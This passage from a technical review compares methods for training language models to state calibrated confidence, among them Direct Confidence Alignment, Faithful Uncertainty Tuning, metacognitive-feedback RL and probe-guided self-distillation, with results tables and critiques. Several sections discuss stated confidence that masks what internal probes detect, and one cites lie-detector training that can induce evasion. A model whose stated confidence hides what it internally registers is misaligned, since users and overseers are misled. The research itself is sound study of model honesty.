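Accuracy did not fall, and the AUROC on MinervaMath rose from 0.62 to 0.73. Since the reward was identical, the model trained without CalibSFT had evidently not learned to report all the information about correctness that a model of this kind can. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from trying more confidence values, because CalibSFT also supplies 34,900 additional labelled examples. These alone raised the AUROC on mathematics to 0.80 before any reinforcement learning.

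Wang and colleagues also list results for "token probability" and "self-consistency" in the RLCR models, but both measures reuse the stated confidence that the reward trained. The first is an average over the digits the model might have written as its confidence, and the second averages the stated confidences of responses that agree on the most common answer. These results therefore don't compare stated confidence with a separate signal, and they can't show whether the answer tokens or hidden states still contain information that the stated confidence omits.

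## Training stated confidence to match the model's own answer probabilities

Rewards for correctness need an answer key, and for many questions nobody has one. With a target inside the model, developers only have to run it and record how probable its answer was, or how often it gives that answer again. The goal is then faithfulness instead of calibration. (Whether that makes the report honest is a separate question.)

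### Overwriting the stated number

*Direct Confidence Alignment* applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. The model picks an option and states its confidence, and the researchers record the probability it gave to the answer token. They then copy the response and replace the stated confidence with that probability. If the model answered B with 95% confidence but gave the B token a probability of 0.62, the copy has the same answer with 62% confidence. The original and the copy form a preference pair, with the copy as the preferred response. No step checks whether the answer is correct, so wrong answers stay in the data.

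The researchers train on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response y⁺ more likely relative to a rejected response y⁻. The loss is

loss = −ln σ(β [ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The two responses share every token before the number, so those tokens cancel out of the difference. When the number comes after the answer, the loss therefore doesn't directly train the answer. The loss also ignores the size of the error. The pair marks 62 as better than 95 but doesn't indicate that 70 would be a smaller error than 95.

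The training questions came from CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The tests also included two datasets not used in training, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. The table gives averages over all four datasets, before and after training. The gap is stated confidence minus answer probability, in percentage points.

| Model | Rank correlation | Mean absolute gap | Standard deviation of the gap |
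|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34 → 0.42 | 9.9 → 5.0 | 17.0 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 → 0.13 | 23.0 → 48.9 | 25.6 → 22.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 → 0.23 | 38.7 → 44.0 | 41.2 → 22.9 |

Only Gemma improved on all three measures. Mistral's mean absolute gap on CosmosQA rose from 19.5 to 52.5 points, even though half the training questions came from that dataset. With a standard deviation of 23.2 points after training, a mean gap that large implies an average offset of at least √(52.5² − 23.2²) ≈ 47 points in one direction. Most of the mismatch was therefore a shift common to Mistral's answers. A loss that only ranks pairs of numbers could cause this kind of overshoot, but the experiments do not establish the cause.

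*Direct Confidence Alignment* cautions that part of Gemma's gain may be a collapse toward high numbers. Before training, both Gemma's stated confidence and its answer probabilities were mostly between 90% and 100%. Most of the preferred numbers were in that range too, so training may have reinforced a habit of stating high values. A model that always stated 95% would also have a small mean gap, but it would have no rank correlation. The rise in rank correlation to 0.42 therefore suggests that Gemma did not collapse completely.

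Training also changed the models' answers. Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 47% to 64%, while Mistral's on TruthfulQA fell from 33% to 21%. Gemma's accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. Because the preference pairs contain the original model's probabilities, the target becomes outdated wherever training changes the answers.

### What a perfect match would hide

If the method had worked perfectly, stated confidence would always have equaled answer probability. The two would then have had the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC, and stated confidence would have contained every error in the answer probability.

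The hundred-question example can show what this costs. Suppose the answer probability there is 0.95 for 70 answers and 0.6 for 30, distributed like this:

| Answer probability | Probe gives 0.9 | Probe gives 0.15 | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 45 of 50 right | 3 of 20 right | 48 of 70 right |
| 0.6 | 9 of 10 right | 3 of 20 right | 12 of 30 right |

Even when stated confidence perfectly matches the model's answer probabilities, it has an ECE of about 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than the 0.24 from stating 0.6 every time. A user who trusts the answers stated with 0.95 confidence accepts 22 wrong ones, and the probe gave a low value to 17 of those. Training the model to match this target better would not remove this masking, because the match is already perfect.

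A model that used the information in the probe reading would receive a higher reward under RLCR but a lower one under this target. Lowering its stated confidence from 0.95 to 0.15 on the 20 doubtful answers would create a gap of 0.8 from the answer probability on each, even though 17 of them are wrong. A model that matches this target perfectly therefore leaves out of its stated confidence any evidence that another signal contains but answer probability misses.

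The method can still be useful, because matched stated confidence would tell outside users the answer probability, which many interfaces withhold. *Direct Confidence Alignment* presents the match as a gain in transparency and consistency, and notes that the method helps most when answer probability is better calibrated than stated confidence. Its alignment measures cannot show whether that condition holds, because they compare stated confidence only with answer probability, not with correctness.

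### From sampled answers to hedges

When the answer is A, B, C or D, the probability of that single token works as a target for stated confidence. In free text, paraphrases of the same answer split its probability. Sampling avoids this because the share of samples with the same meaning estimates the total probability of that meaning.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use such samples to train models to hedge. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), builds each training example in five steps:

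1. Sample a response from the model's full distribution, without favoring the likeliest tokens.
2. Split the response into assertions.
3. Estimate the confidence in each assertion as the share of other sampled responses that do not contradict it.
4. Pick a hedge for that value, such as "possible" for 0.4 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.7, or "certain" above 0.9.
5. Combine the hedged assertions into a new response.

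The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a dataset about people and works that are often obscure. At least 98% of the responses made a single assertion, so the researchers skipped the second step. In one version of FUT, another language model works the hedge into the sentence. In the other, a fixed phrase such as "It is likely." follows the answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the hedged responses.

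No step uses an answer key, so a mistake the model makes consistently gets a confident label. If a model wrongly answered "York" in all ten samples, its training example would present that answer as certain. Eikema and colleagues accept this because they hold earlier training responsible for whether answers are right, and FUT only for how the model communicates its uncertainty.

Low agreement can make a model's best guess sound like a denial. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained OLMo2 13B, an open model, replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. The hedge matches the model's low agreement on that name, but a reader could easily miss that Elsley was its best guess.

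### The faithfulness score

To measure the result, Eikema and colleagues compare the confidence C(a) in each assertion *a* with its *decisiveness* D(a), which is how certain the assertion sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 rates the decisiveness, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with labels the researchers assigned by hand. The *faithfulness score* of a response with *n* assertions is

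F = 1 − (1/n) Σ |D(a) − C(a)|

An answer with a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.3 if the model states it as plain fact, and 0.95 if the model hedges it in a way that conveys a confidence of 0.25. The score for a whole dataset is calculated by sorting responses into ten confidence ranges, averaging F within each, and averaging the ten results with equal weight. This stops a model from scoring well just by sounding certain on a dataset where its confidence is nearly always high.

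Before training, OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 on PopQA, or 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. After FUT, it scored 0.78 with hedges inside the sentence and 0.73 with hedges after it. The version with hedges inside the sentence scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets, so the gain was not limited to the training questions.

These scores are hard to interpret because a model can score well above 0.5 even when its hedges have nothing to do with its confidence. If a model called every answer "possible", with a decisiveness of 0.5, its decisiveness would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average. It would score 0.75, almost as much as the trained model. Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedges are unrelated to its confidence, but that holds for a model that always sounds certain. Its faithfulness in each confidence range equals its confidence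 there, and the average over the ten ranges is 0.5.

The trained model did not do that. It called 34% of its PopQA answers "impossible" and 2% "certain", with the rest in between. Using the same mix of hedges at random would have scored roughly 0.63. The model scored 0.15 higher, which is evidence that its hedges follow sampled agreement. The highest score, 0.81, came from a third version of FUT, which predicts a number with an added output layer instead of writing a hedge. This version gave no PopQA answer a confidence above 0.8, and a score based on average distance can easily reward avoiding high values.

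### Whether the answers stayed the same

FUT should change how the model talks about its answers and leave the answers alone. Eikema and colleagues support this with a short argument. Let *f* be the procedure that adds hedges, and let *n(y)* be the content of a response *y* once one ignores its hedges. Adding a hedge does not change who or what the response names, so

n(f(y)) = n(y)

The hedged responses have the same distribution over answers as the original ones. For example, if 70% of the original samples name Woody Allen as a film's director, then 70% of the hedged versions do too.

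The proof applies to the relabeling procedure but not to the fine-tuned model, which only learns to imitate the procedure's output. The training data also differ from what the proof assumes, because the researchers drew equal numbers of examples from ten confidence ranges to balance the hedges. When nine of ten samples give one answer and the tenth gives another, the two answers fall in different ranges, and drawing from those ranges at different rates can change the nine-to-one ratio.

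To measure how much training shifted the model's answers, Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each PopQA question before training and 20 after, grouped all 40 by meaning, and computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the groups' shares. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have no answer in common. The distances after FUT were close to those between two sets of samples from the original model. The version of FUT that places hedges after the sentence changed the answers less than asking the original model to express uncertainty did. With 20 samples, a small shift would be hard to tell from chance. A language model also did the grouping, and its groups matched the researchers' own only moderately.

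Accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 3.6 points on the three question sets. The largest drop was on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 44.7% to 41.1%. FUT therefore mostly preserves the answers, and does so much better than the preference training did for Llama and Mistral.

### Rewarding the match directly

Reinforcement learning can train toward the same target without first building hedged examples. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) have a model state a confidence score after each sentence and reward it when the score matches the agreement among its sampled responses. The reward also includes terms for correctness, calibration and format, so faithfulness is the main target but not the only one.

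The new element, *metacognitive feedback*, asks the model to predict how well it did. For each response, F_gold is the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.10 of sampled agreement, and F_pred is the model's own estimate of that share. The accuracy of this self-judgment is

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

The training method compares each response with the others in its group. Let *f* be a response's faithfulness reward, *o* the sum of its other rewards, and f̄ and ō the group averages. The *advantage*, which sets how strongly training reinforces the response, is

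A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄)(1 + Z) if f > f̄, and A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄) otherwise

Suppose two responses have numbers that all match and faithfulness rewards 0.2 above average. If the model predicted a match of 0.9 for the first, Z is 0.99 and the faithfulness part of its advantage is 0.2 × 1.99 ≈ 0.40. If it predicted 0.3 for the second, Z is 0.51 and that part is about 0.30. An accurate self-judgment therefore raises the advantage of a faithful response, but it cannot make up for a lack of faithfulness.

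Liu and colleagues tested the models on ten datasets and scored them with a variant of the dataset-level faithfulness score. This variant averages only over the range of confidence a model actually has, so their scores can't be compared with the 0.78 above.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| FUT | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-judgment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
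| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |

On this score too, a constant report in the middle of the range would get about 0.75 or more. But the trained models were about equally faithful at low, middle and high confidence on PopQA, which a constant report could not achieve. The two kinds of reinforcement learning differ only in the scaling by Z, so comparing them isolates its effect. The comparison with FUT is less fair. Liu and colleagues used a single dataset for reinforcement learning, but they had first fine-tuned their models on responses with agreement labels from all ten test tasks, about 200 questions from each, while FUT used only PopQA.

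A deeper problem is that a model can improve the match by changing its answers when the target comes from the model itself during training. The 32 responses that training samples for each question also provide the estimate of sampled agreement. Suppose 70% of them answer York, which is wrong, 10% give each of three other cities, and all of them state a confidence of 0.9. The gap is 0.2 for York and 0.8 for the others, so a reward for small gaps reinforces York, and agreement on York rises toward 0.9. The stated confidence is then faithful, but only because the model gives the same wrong answer more often. The correctness reward pushes against this when a grader marks York as wrong, but nothing would do so without an answer key.

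### Ten samples and a missing half of the data

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* bases its confidence labels on correctness, although its title suggests agreement among samples. It samples ten answers per question and uses an answer key to set the label by how many are correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. If all ten answers were York, which is wrong, the sampled agreement would be 1 but the label would be 5%. These labels therefore avoid the confident mistakes that FUT would teach.

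The study registered its plan and stopping rule before collecting any evaluation data, and the planned version failed. To avoid training Gemma 3 4B on wrong answers, the plan kept only questions on which the most common of the ten answers was correct. That left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, most with a label of 95%. The model could do well by always stating 95%, and it almost always did. Its AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the stopping rule ended the planned experiment.

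An unplanned second run restored the other 893 questions, with training otherwise unchanged, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. Training with shuffled labels gave 0.501, so the gain came from the labels rather than from learning a format. Excluding the wrong answers had removed most of the low-confidence examples. This fits RLCR's slow progress when it starts from models that rarely state low confidence, though here the examples were missing because of how the training data was chosen.

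The rescued model mostly sorted its answers into likely right and likely wrong, and its stated confidence was poorly calibrated. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77% were right, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. In the training data, 85% of questions had either no correct samples or ten, so the model saw few examples of intermediate confidence. Accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. It had fallen by just as much in the first run, where every training answer was correct, so the wrong answers in the second training set may not be the cause.

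Before training, the study also fitted probes to the model's hidden states at six positions. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.837 on the test questions, higher than the trained model's stated confidence. This shows that the original model's hidden states contained more information about correctness than the trained model's stated confidence conveyed after training on ten-sample labels. It does not prove that the trained model's stated confidence leaves something out, because that model gave different answers. The result needs replication because it comes from one small model and one training seed, and the successful version was not planned in advance.

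### Different estimators, different verdicts

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested how much a faithfulness score depends on the method used to estimate the model's own uncertainty in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. They kept a model's written reasoning fixed, rated how decisive each step sounded, and compared the ratings with three estimates of confidence. The first uses the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The second combines token probabilities with the similarity between hidden states in successive steps. The third resamples each step from the same preceding text and counts how often the new version is consistent with the original.

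In one example, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence in a legal text overruled an earlier decision. It correctly answered no, and its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.565. The table shows the three estimators' scores for this reasoning, and then the average faithfulness of two models over five datasets.

| Estimator | Confidence, legal example | Faithfulness, legal example | DeepSeek-R1-8B, average | QwQ-32B, average |
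|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.676 | 0.870 | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Hidden states with token probabilities | 0.726 | 0.747 | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Resampled steps | 0.880 | 0.615 | 0.660 | 0.674 |

The same words look fairly faithful by one estimate and much less faithful by another. In the legal example, the model wrote openly about its doubts but reasoned in much the same way each time it continued from the same point, so resampling gave high confidence to hesitant text. The choice of estimate also affects which model looks better, with DeepSeek-R1-8B more faithful by the first two and QwQ-32B by the last.

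Some of this disagreement comes only from how the numbers are scaled. The token-probability estimate has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap it at 1, and a different divisor would change every gap. Rank correlations largely avoid this problem, but they also differ between the two estimates. Across whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-probability estimate and at 0.10 with the resampling estimate.

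Gani and colleagues did not test models trained for faithfulness, so what follows about such models is an inference. If two estimators give 0.676 and 0.880, a stated confidence that matches one exactly misses the other by 0.204, and one halfway between misses both by 0.102. FUT and metacognitive feedback both train toward sampled agreement and measure success by it, while *Direct Confidence Alignment* trains toward answer probability and measures success by that. Success at matching one signal therefore does not establish a match with the other.

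Sampled agreement is the usual choice of estimator, but the basis for it is weak. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which compared faithfulness in 16 models, adopted it after other estimators matched the decisiveness of the models' language poorly in preliminary experiments. Choosing the estimator that best fits the models' words makes those words look more faithful, so an independent reason to prefer one estimator would help. A method that aims at correctness can also look less faithful by this standard. In the same study, a prompting method designed to improve calibration lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

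## Training stated confidence to match a readout of hidden states

Answer probability and sampled agreement measure how likely a model is to write an answer, whether or not the answer is right. A probe readout also comes from inside the model, but it tracks correctness because researchers fit the probe to graded answers.

A probe that reads a model's hidden states can track correctness much better than the model's stated confidence does. Xi and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3-14B, using ten responses to each of 4,000 questions from four factual benchmarks. They fitted the probe only to questions from TriviaQA. On new TriviaQA questions, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.178, and the probe had one of 0.015. On the other three benchmarks, the ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.436 to 0.661, while the probe's never exceeded 0.078. The probe also had the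 higher AUROC on all four. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that probes did better than stated confidence in three domains. Its probes were mostly better calibrated when they read hidden states from after the solution instead of before it.

### From probe score to stated number

A user who sees only text can't run a probe. *Probe-guided self-distillation* (Probe-SD), the method of Xi and colleagues, therefore uses the probe to edit training data and then discards it. Self-distillation means training a model on outputs from the same model. The method has five steps:

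1. The reasoning model answers each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions 20 times. Each response contains a chain of thought, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. The probe reads the hidden state just before each answer and gives a probability *p*.
3. A script replaces the stated confidence with 100*p*, rounded to a whole number from 1 to 100. It also replaces any confidence number in the chain of thought.
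4. A filter keeps one response per question whose wording fits the new number.
5. The researchers fine-tune the base model, the version of Qwen3-14B from before its developers taught it to reason and follow instructions, on 10,000 of these responses. The tokens of the final number count three times as much as the others.

In the City of Culture example, the model put its confidence in York at around 85% in its reasoning because it had "heard this before". The script changed both this number and the final one to 66 but kept the explanation. The reason the model gave for 85 now appears as the reason for 66, so the student (the model trained on these responses) learns to pair explanations with numbers that came from somewhere else.

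The filter is meant to remove responses in which the new number clashes with the text, as when "definitely true" appears next to a confidence of 35. It first rejects responses that contain several or conflicting confidence numbers. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, then rates the coherence of the remaining responses from 1 to 5. The filter starts with the responses closest to the question's average probe score and keeps the first one rated 5. The coherence check does not use the correct answer.

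This filtering step can distort the training data. When Ministral-3-8B, the other model in the study, was unsure, it often wrote long reasoning with several conflicting confidence numbers. Only about 19% of its responses with a probe score below 0.2 passed the filter, and its average probe score rose from 0.636 to 0.672, while Qwen's average barely changed.

### Comparison with other labels

Xi and colleagues ran the same pipeline with two other labels: sampled agreement and the question's *empirical accuracy*, which is the share of its sampled answers that were right. They also trained ConfTuner on the same model and tested a variant, Probe-SD-Q, that labels each response with the average probe score over all 20 responses to its question. The last three columns show averages over the other three benchmarks.

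| Stated confidence, Qwen3-14B | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other | AUROC, other | Brier score, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Empirical-accuracy labels | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Sampled-agreement labels | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
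| Probe-SD-Q | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

The new confidence numbers caused the improvement. When the researchers fine-tuned on the model's responses without changing the stated confidence, the ECE on the other benchmarks stayed at 0.522. Accuracy was about the same with and without the new numbers.

Much of the gain comes from separating right answers from wrong ones. The student was right on 74.9% of TriviaQA answers, so a constant confidence of 0.749 would have a Brier score of about 0.188. Probe-SD scored 0.092. On the other benchmarks, stating each benchmark's own accuracy for every answer would score about 0.175 on average. Probe-SD and ConfTuner did better than that, but the students trained on empirical accuracy and sampled agreement did not. On SimpleQA, however, where the student was right only 7.6% of the time, Probe-SD's score of 0.105 was worse than the constant's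 0.070.

Sampled agreement was a poor label mainly where it differed from the probe. On 134 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the average probe score was far above sampled agreement. The model was right 77% of the time on these questions, which is closer to the probe's average of 0.84 than to the average agreement of 0.39.

Before settling on fine-tuning, Xi and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a reward like RLCR's. In their longest run, of 437 steps, mean stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. They had tuned these runs only lightly, so this is not a fair test of RLCR. But it fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning rarely reinforces confidence values the model seldom states, whereas fine-tuning can supply those values directly.

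*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) used a probe as the training target for stated confidence in eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. Figures above 100% suggest that a linear probe is not an upper limit on what a model can report. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version closed only 66% of the gap, as measured from the model's probabilities over possible confidence tokens rather than the number it wrote.

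### Why a less accurate label taught better

Training on empirical accuracy produced a worse-calibrated student than training on the average probe score, even though empirical accuracy measures how often the model gets a question right. With ten samples, empirical accuracy had a typical error of 0.077 as an estimate of the model's true accuracy on a question, compared with 0.187 for the average probe score.

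To find out why, Xi and colleagues separated each label's ranking of the training responses from its set of values. They trained two hybrid students, each on the ranking from one label and the values from the other.

| Ranking from | Values from | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical accuracy | Empirical accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 |
| Empirical accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 |
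| Probe | Empirical accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 |

The probe's less extreme values helped on TriviaQA but not elsewhere. Its ranking alone produced about 70% of the improvement on the other benchmarks. Nearly all of that benefit, measured by the Brier score, came from questions that the students almost never answered correctly. On those questions, the student trained with empirical-accuracy labels stated an average confidence of 0.29, while the one trained with the probe's ranking stated 0.18.

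Xi and colleagues suggest that the student can learn a probe label more easily than empirical accuracy. The label contains only what a linear readout can extract from the hidden state, and the student can compute something similar as it writes. Empirical accuracy also reflects differences between questions that the hidden state may not encode. The student can memorise these differences for its training questions, but memorising them doesn't help with new questions.

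The students' fit to their own training labels supports this account. Among 1,000 training questions, 104 had an empirical accuracy below 0.05. On these questions, the student trained on empirical-accuracy labels differed from its labels by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.14 for Probe-SD. But the explanation assumes that the base model and the reasoning model have similar hidden states, since the probe read only the reasoning model's. The researchers ran this analysis only on Qwen.

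Probe labels also did better on MMLU, where the model can guess among four options. Probe-SD had an ECE of 0.023, compared with 0.109 with empirical-accuracy labels.

### Ranking questions and ranking answers

A confidence signal can have a high AUROC without distinguishing a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets nine answers right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. If its confidence is 0.9 for every answer to the easy question and 0.1 for every answer to the hard one, its ECE is zero. Of the 100 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has higher confidence in 81 and the two tie in 18, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. But the *within-question AUROC*, which compares only right and wrong answers to the same question, is 0.5, because all answers to the same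 question have equal confidence.

The probe that Xi and colleagues used is much better at identifying questions the model can answer than at identifying which of its answers is right. On 1,019 questions where Qwen gave both right and wrong answers, the within-question AUROC was 0.65 for the probe, 0.64 for sampled agreement and 0.60 for stated confidence. On TriviaQA alone, the probe had a within-question AUROC of 0.74, compared with an ordinary AUROC of 0.95.

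This limits the probe's use for choosing answers. With 32 responses per TriviaQA question, picking the one with the highest probe score was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for majority voting, although 87.9% of the questions had at least one right answer among the 32. The trained student's stated confidence also helped little. With 16 responses per question, weighting votes by it raised accuracy over majority voting by only 0.5 percentage points, a difference that could be chance.

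Probe-SD-Q gives every response to a question the same confidence label, so its labels don't indicate which response is right. But its ECE and AUROC were slightly better than Probe-SD's. (For Qwen, the two methods' labels differed little because the filter already favored responses near the question's average.) These measures can therefore improve even when training doesn't teach the model to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. If another signal from the same model can distinguish them, its disagreement with the model's stated confidence is still informative.

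The evidence on whether hidden states contain such a signal is mixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states added little information beyond question difficulty for comparing answers across questions, but they still separated two answers to the same question. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in Qwen.

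Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, also found a signal that helps separate right from wrong answers to the same question. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they measured the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which a signal scored the right answer higher. A linear probe beat the best signal based on token probabilities for every model and question type, by a relative margin of 40% on average. The margin ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

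One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probe still ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above every wrong one.

Different training data may explain part of the contrast with Qwen. Xi and colleagues fitted their Qwen probe to 9,987 responses from 10,000 questions, or about one response per question, so the probe could do well just by learning which questions are hard. Gekhman and colleagues gave their probe a right and a wrong answer to each training question, mostly using questions the model could answer. They did this to teach the probe to compare answers, but they did not test the effect of ordinary training data. Their sampled answers also included many unlikely ones, which may be easier to rank. When they used the probe to choose among the 1,000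 sampled answers, accuracy averaged 23.7%, only slightly above the 22.0% from majority voting.

A stated confidence that describes the question can still be useful. *CALIBER* (2026) trains two separate estimates, one before reasoning of whether the model is likely to solve the problem, and one after reasoning of whether its particular answer is right. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trains only the earlier kind, using an added output layer that reads the hidden state at the end of the question. Training uses agreement among sampled answers first, then about 1,000 questions with graded answers, and reaches 98% of the performance obtained with over 560,000. A user can use such a score to decide when to look elsewhere for help, but the score can't change with the answer the model then gives.

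### Two confidence numbers in one response

ConfTuner had the best AUROC and Brier score outside TriviaQA, but its training covers only the final confidence token. Li and colleagues tested it on instruction-following models, whereas Xi and colleagues applied it to a reasoning model. About 22% of that model's responses mentioned a confidence in the chain of thought before stating the final one. The table shows how often the two differed by more than 20 points.

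| Model | Responses with a confidence in the reasoning | Final number differs by more than 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-14B | 7,818 | 42 (0.5%) |
| After ConfTuner | 8,126 | 2,279 (28.0%) |
| After Probe-SD | 8,949 | 13 (0.1%) |

In a typical ConfTuner case, the reasoning ends with a confidence of "maybe around 60%", and the final number is 20. The two numbers almost always agreed before training, and the loss applied only to the final number. The simplest explanation is that the final number moved while the number in the reasoning stayed near its old value. The mismatch counts can't confirm this, because fine-tuning changes weights that affect both numbers. The distinction in *CALIBER* doesn't explain the gap, since both numbers come at the end of the reasoning in such cases.

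An evaluator who reads only the final confidence would see a well-calibrated model, with an ECE of 0.125 outside TriviaQA, even when the reasoning states a different number. This conflict alone is not evidence of masking. One test would be to take responses with a final confidence of 20 and check whether those that state 60 in the reasoning are right more often than those that state 20. If they are not, ConfTuner has replaced a worse number with a better one and left the old one visible in the reasoning.

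Probe-SD avoids the conflict because its script writes the same number in both places and its filter removes responses whose wording doesn't fit. The 0.1% mismatch therefore shows that the student learned to be consistent, but it doesn't show that both numbers come from the same internal estimate. In a model trained this way, agreement between the reasoning and the final number is no longer an independent check.

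### When the check becomes the target

The probe loses its independence in the same way. Before training, comparing York's 85 with the probe's 0.665 gave evidence about the stated number. Once training has changed that number to match the probe, their agreement mainly shows that the training worked.

On TriviaQA, training brought stated confidence much closer to the probe scores. In the quarter of questions where the original model's stated confidence most exceeded the probe score, the average distance between the two was 0.575. The average distance between the Probe-SD student's stated confidence and the same probe scores was 0.164. But those scores came from the original model's responses, while the student writes its own answers and has its own hidden states, so this comparison can't show whether the student's hidden states contain information that its stated confidence omits.

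A close match can also hide errors that the probe and the student share. Xi and colleagues asked each MMLU question with its options in four orders. When a model's most common answer was the same wrong option in every order, the model almost never gave the right answer.

| Confidence source | Accuracy on these questions | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 4% | 0.89 |
| Original model, probe | 4% | 0.67 |
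| Probe-SD, stated | 6% | 0.69 |

The student's confidence and the probe's average are both about 0.6 too high, even though they are within 0.02 of each other, which looks like a faithful report. Agreement among sampled answers can't reveal such repeated errors either, so finding them requires an answer key or another outside source.

Training on an internal readout can make that readout less trustworthy but doesn't always, as Cundy and Gleave (2025) found with lie detectors in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. In Probe-SD, the probe scored the original model's responses before the student's training began, so the student got no reward for changing its hidden states to suit the probe. The more immediate problem is that the student learns the probe's mistakes, which the same probe can't reveal.

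A better check would fit a new probe to the student's own hidden states, using new graded answers. Probing another layer may add little independence. In the original Qwen model, probes worked about equally well across a broad range of middle layers, and a nonlinear probe was not consistently better than the linear one. Probes with similar scores can still make different mistakes, but those trained on the same kind of graded answers may well fail in similar cases. Changing the training data is more promising. A probe trained on right and wrong answers to the same question, like Gekhman and colleagues' probe, would test the distinction between those answers, which the Probe-SD target captures poorly.

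Probe-SD training also made the model's confidence more coherent, although it did not directly target coherence. Xi and colleagues measured this without a probe by adding up the confidence a model gave to mutually exclusive answers to the same question, a sum that should not exceed 1. The sum averaged 2.29 for the original model and 1.38 for Probe-SD, and the share of questions with a sum above 2 fell from 33.3% to 13.3%. The remaining excess is what one would expect if confidence depends mostly on the question, because competing answers would then get similar numbers.

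## What calibration training changes inside the model

A probe can find information about correctness in a model's hidden states even if the model never uses it to state a confidence. To learn what the stated confidence depends on, researchers change the hidden states and check whether the stated confidence changes. They have done this mostly in models not trained for calibration, and those results provide a baseline for judging what training changes.

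### Where the number comes from

Kumaran and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's own short answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at the line break can't depend on the later instructions. The line break should therefore play a special part in the rating only if the model formed a confidence estimate while processing the answer and stored it there, rather than working out its confidence on request.

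The researchers first used *steering*, which adds a vector to the hidden state at one position and layer. The vector pointed from low-confidence answers toward high-confidence ones. Adding it at the line break raised the rating and subtracting it there lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering one token after the line break had no effect.

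*Patching* gave a similar result. When the researchers overwrote the answer tokens with averages from other questions, the rating fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original state at only the line break partly recovered the rating, with the largest effect at layer 25.

To test whether the line break stores a confidence estimate or the answer's content, the researchers swapped its hidden state between questions. Replacing a high-confidence answer's state with one from a low-confidence answer lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between equally confident answers.

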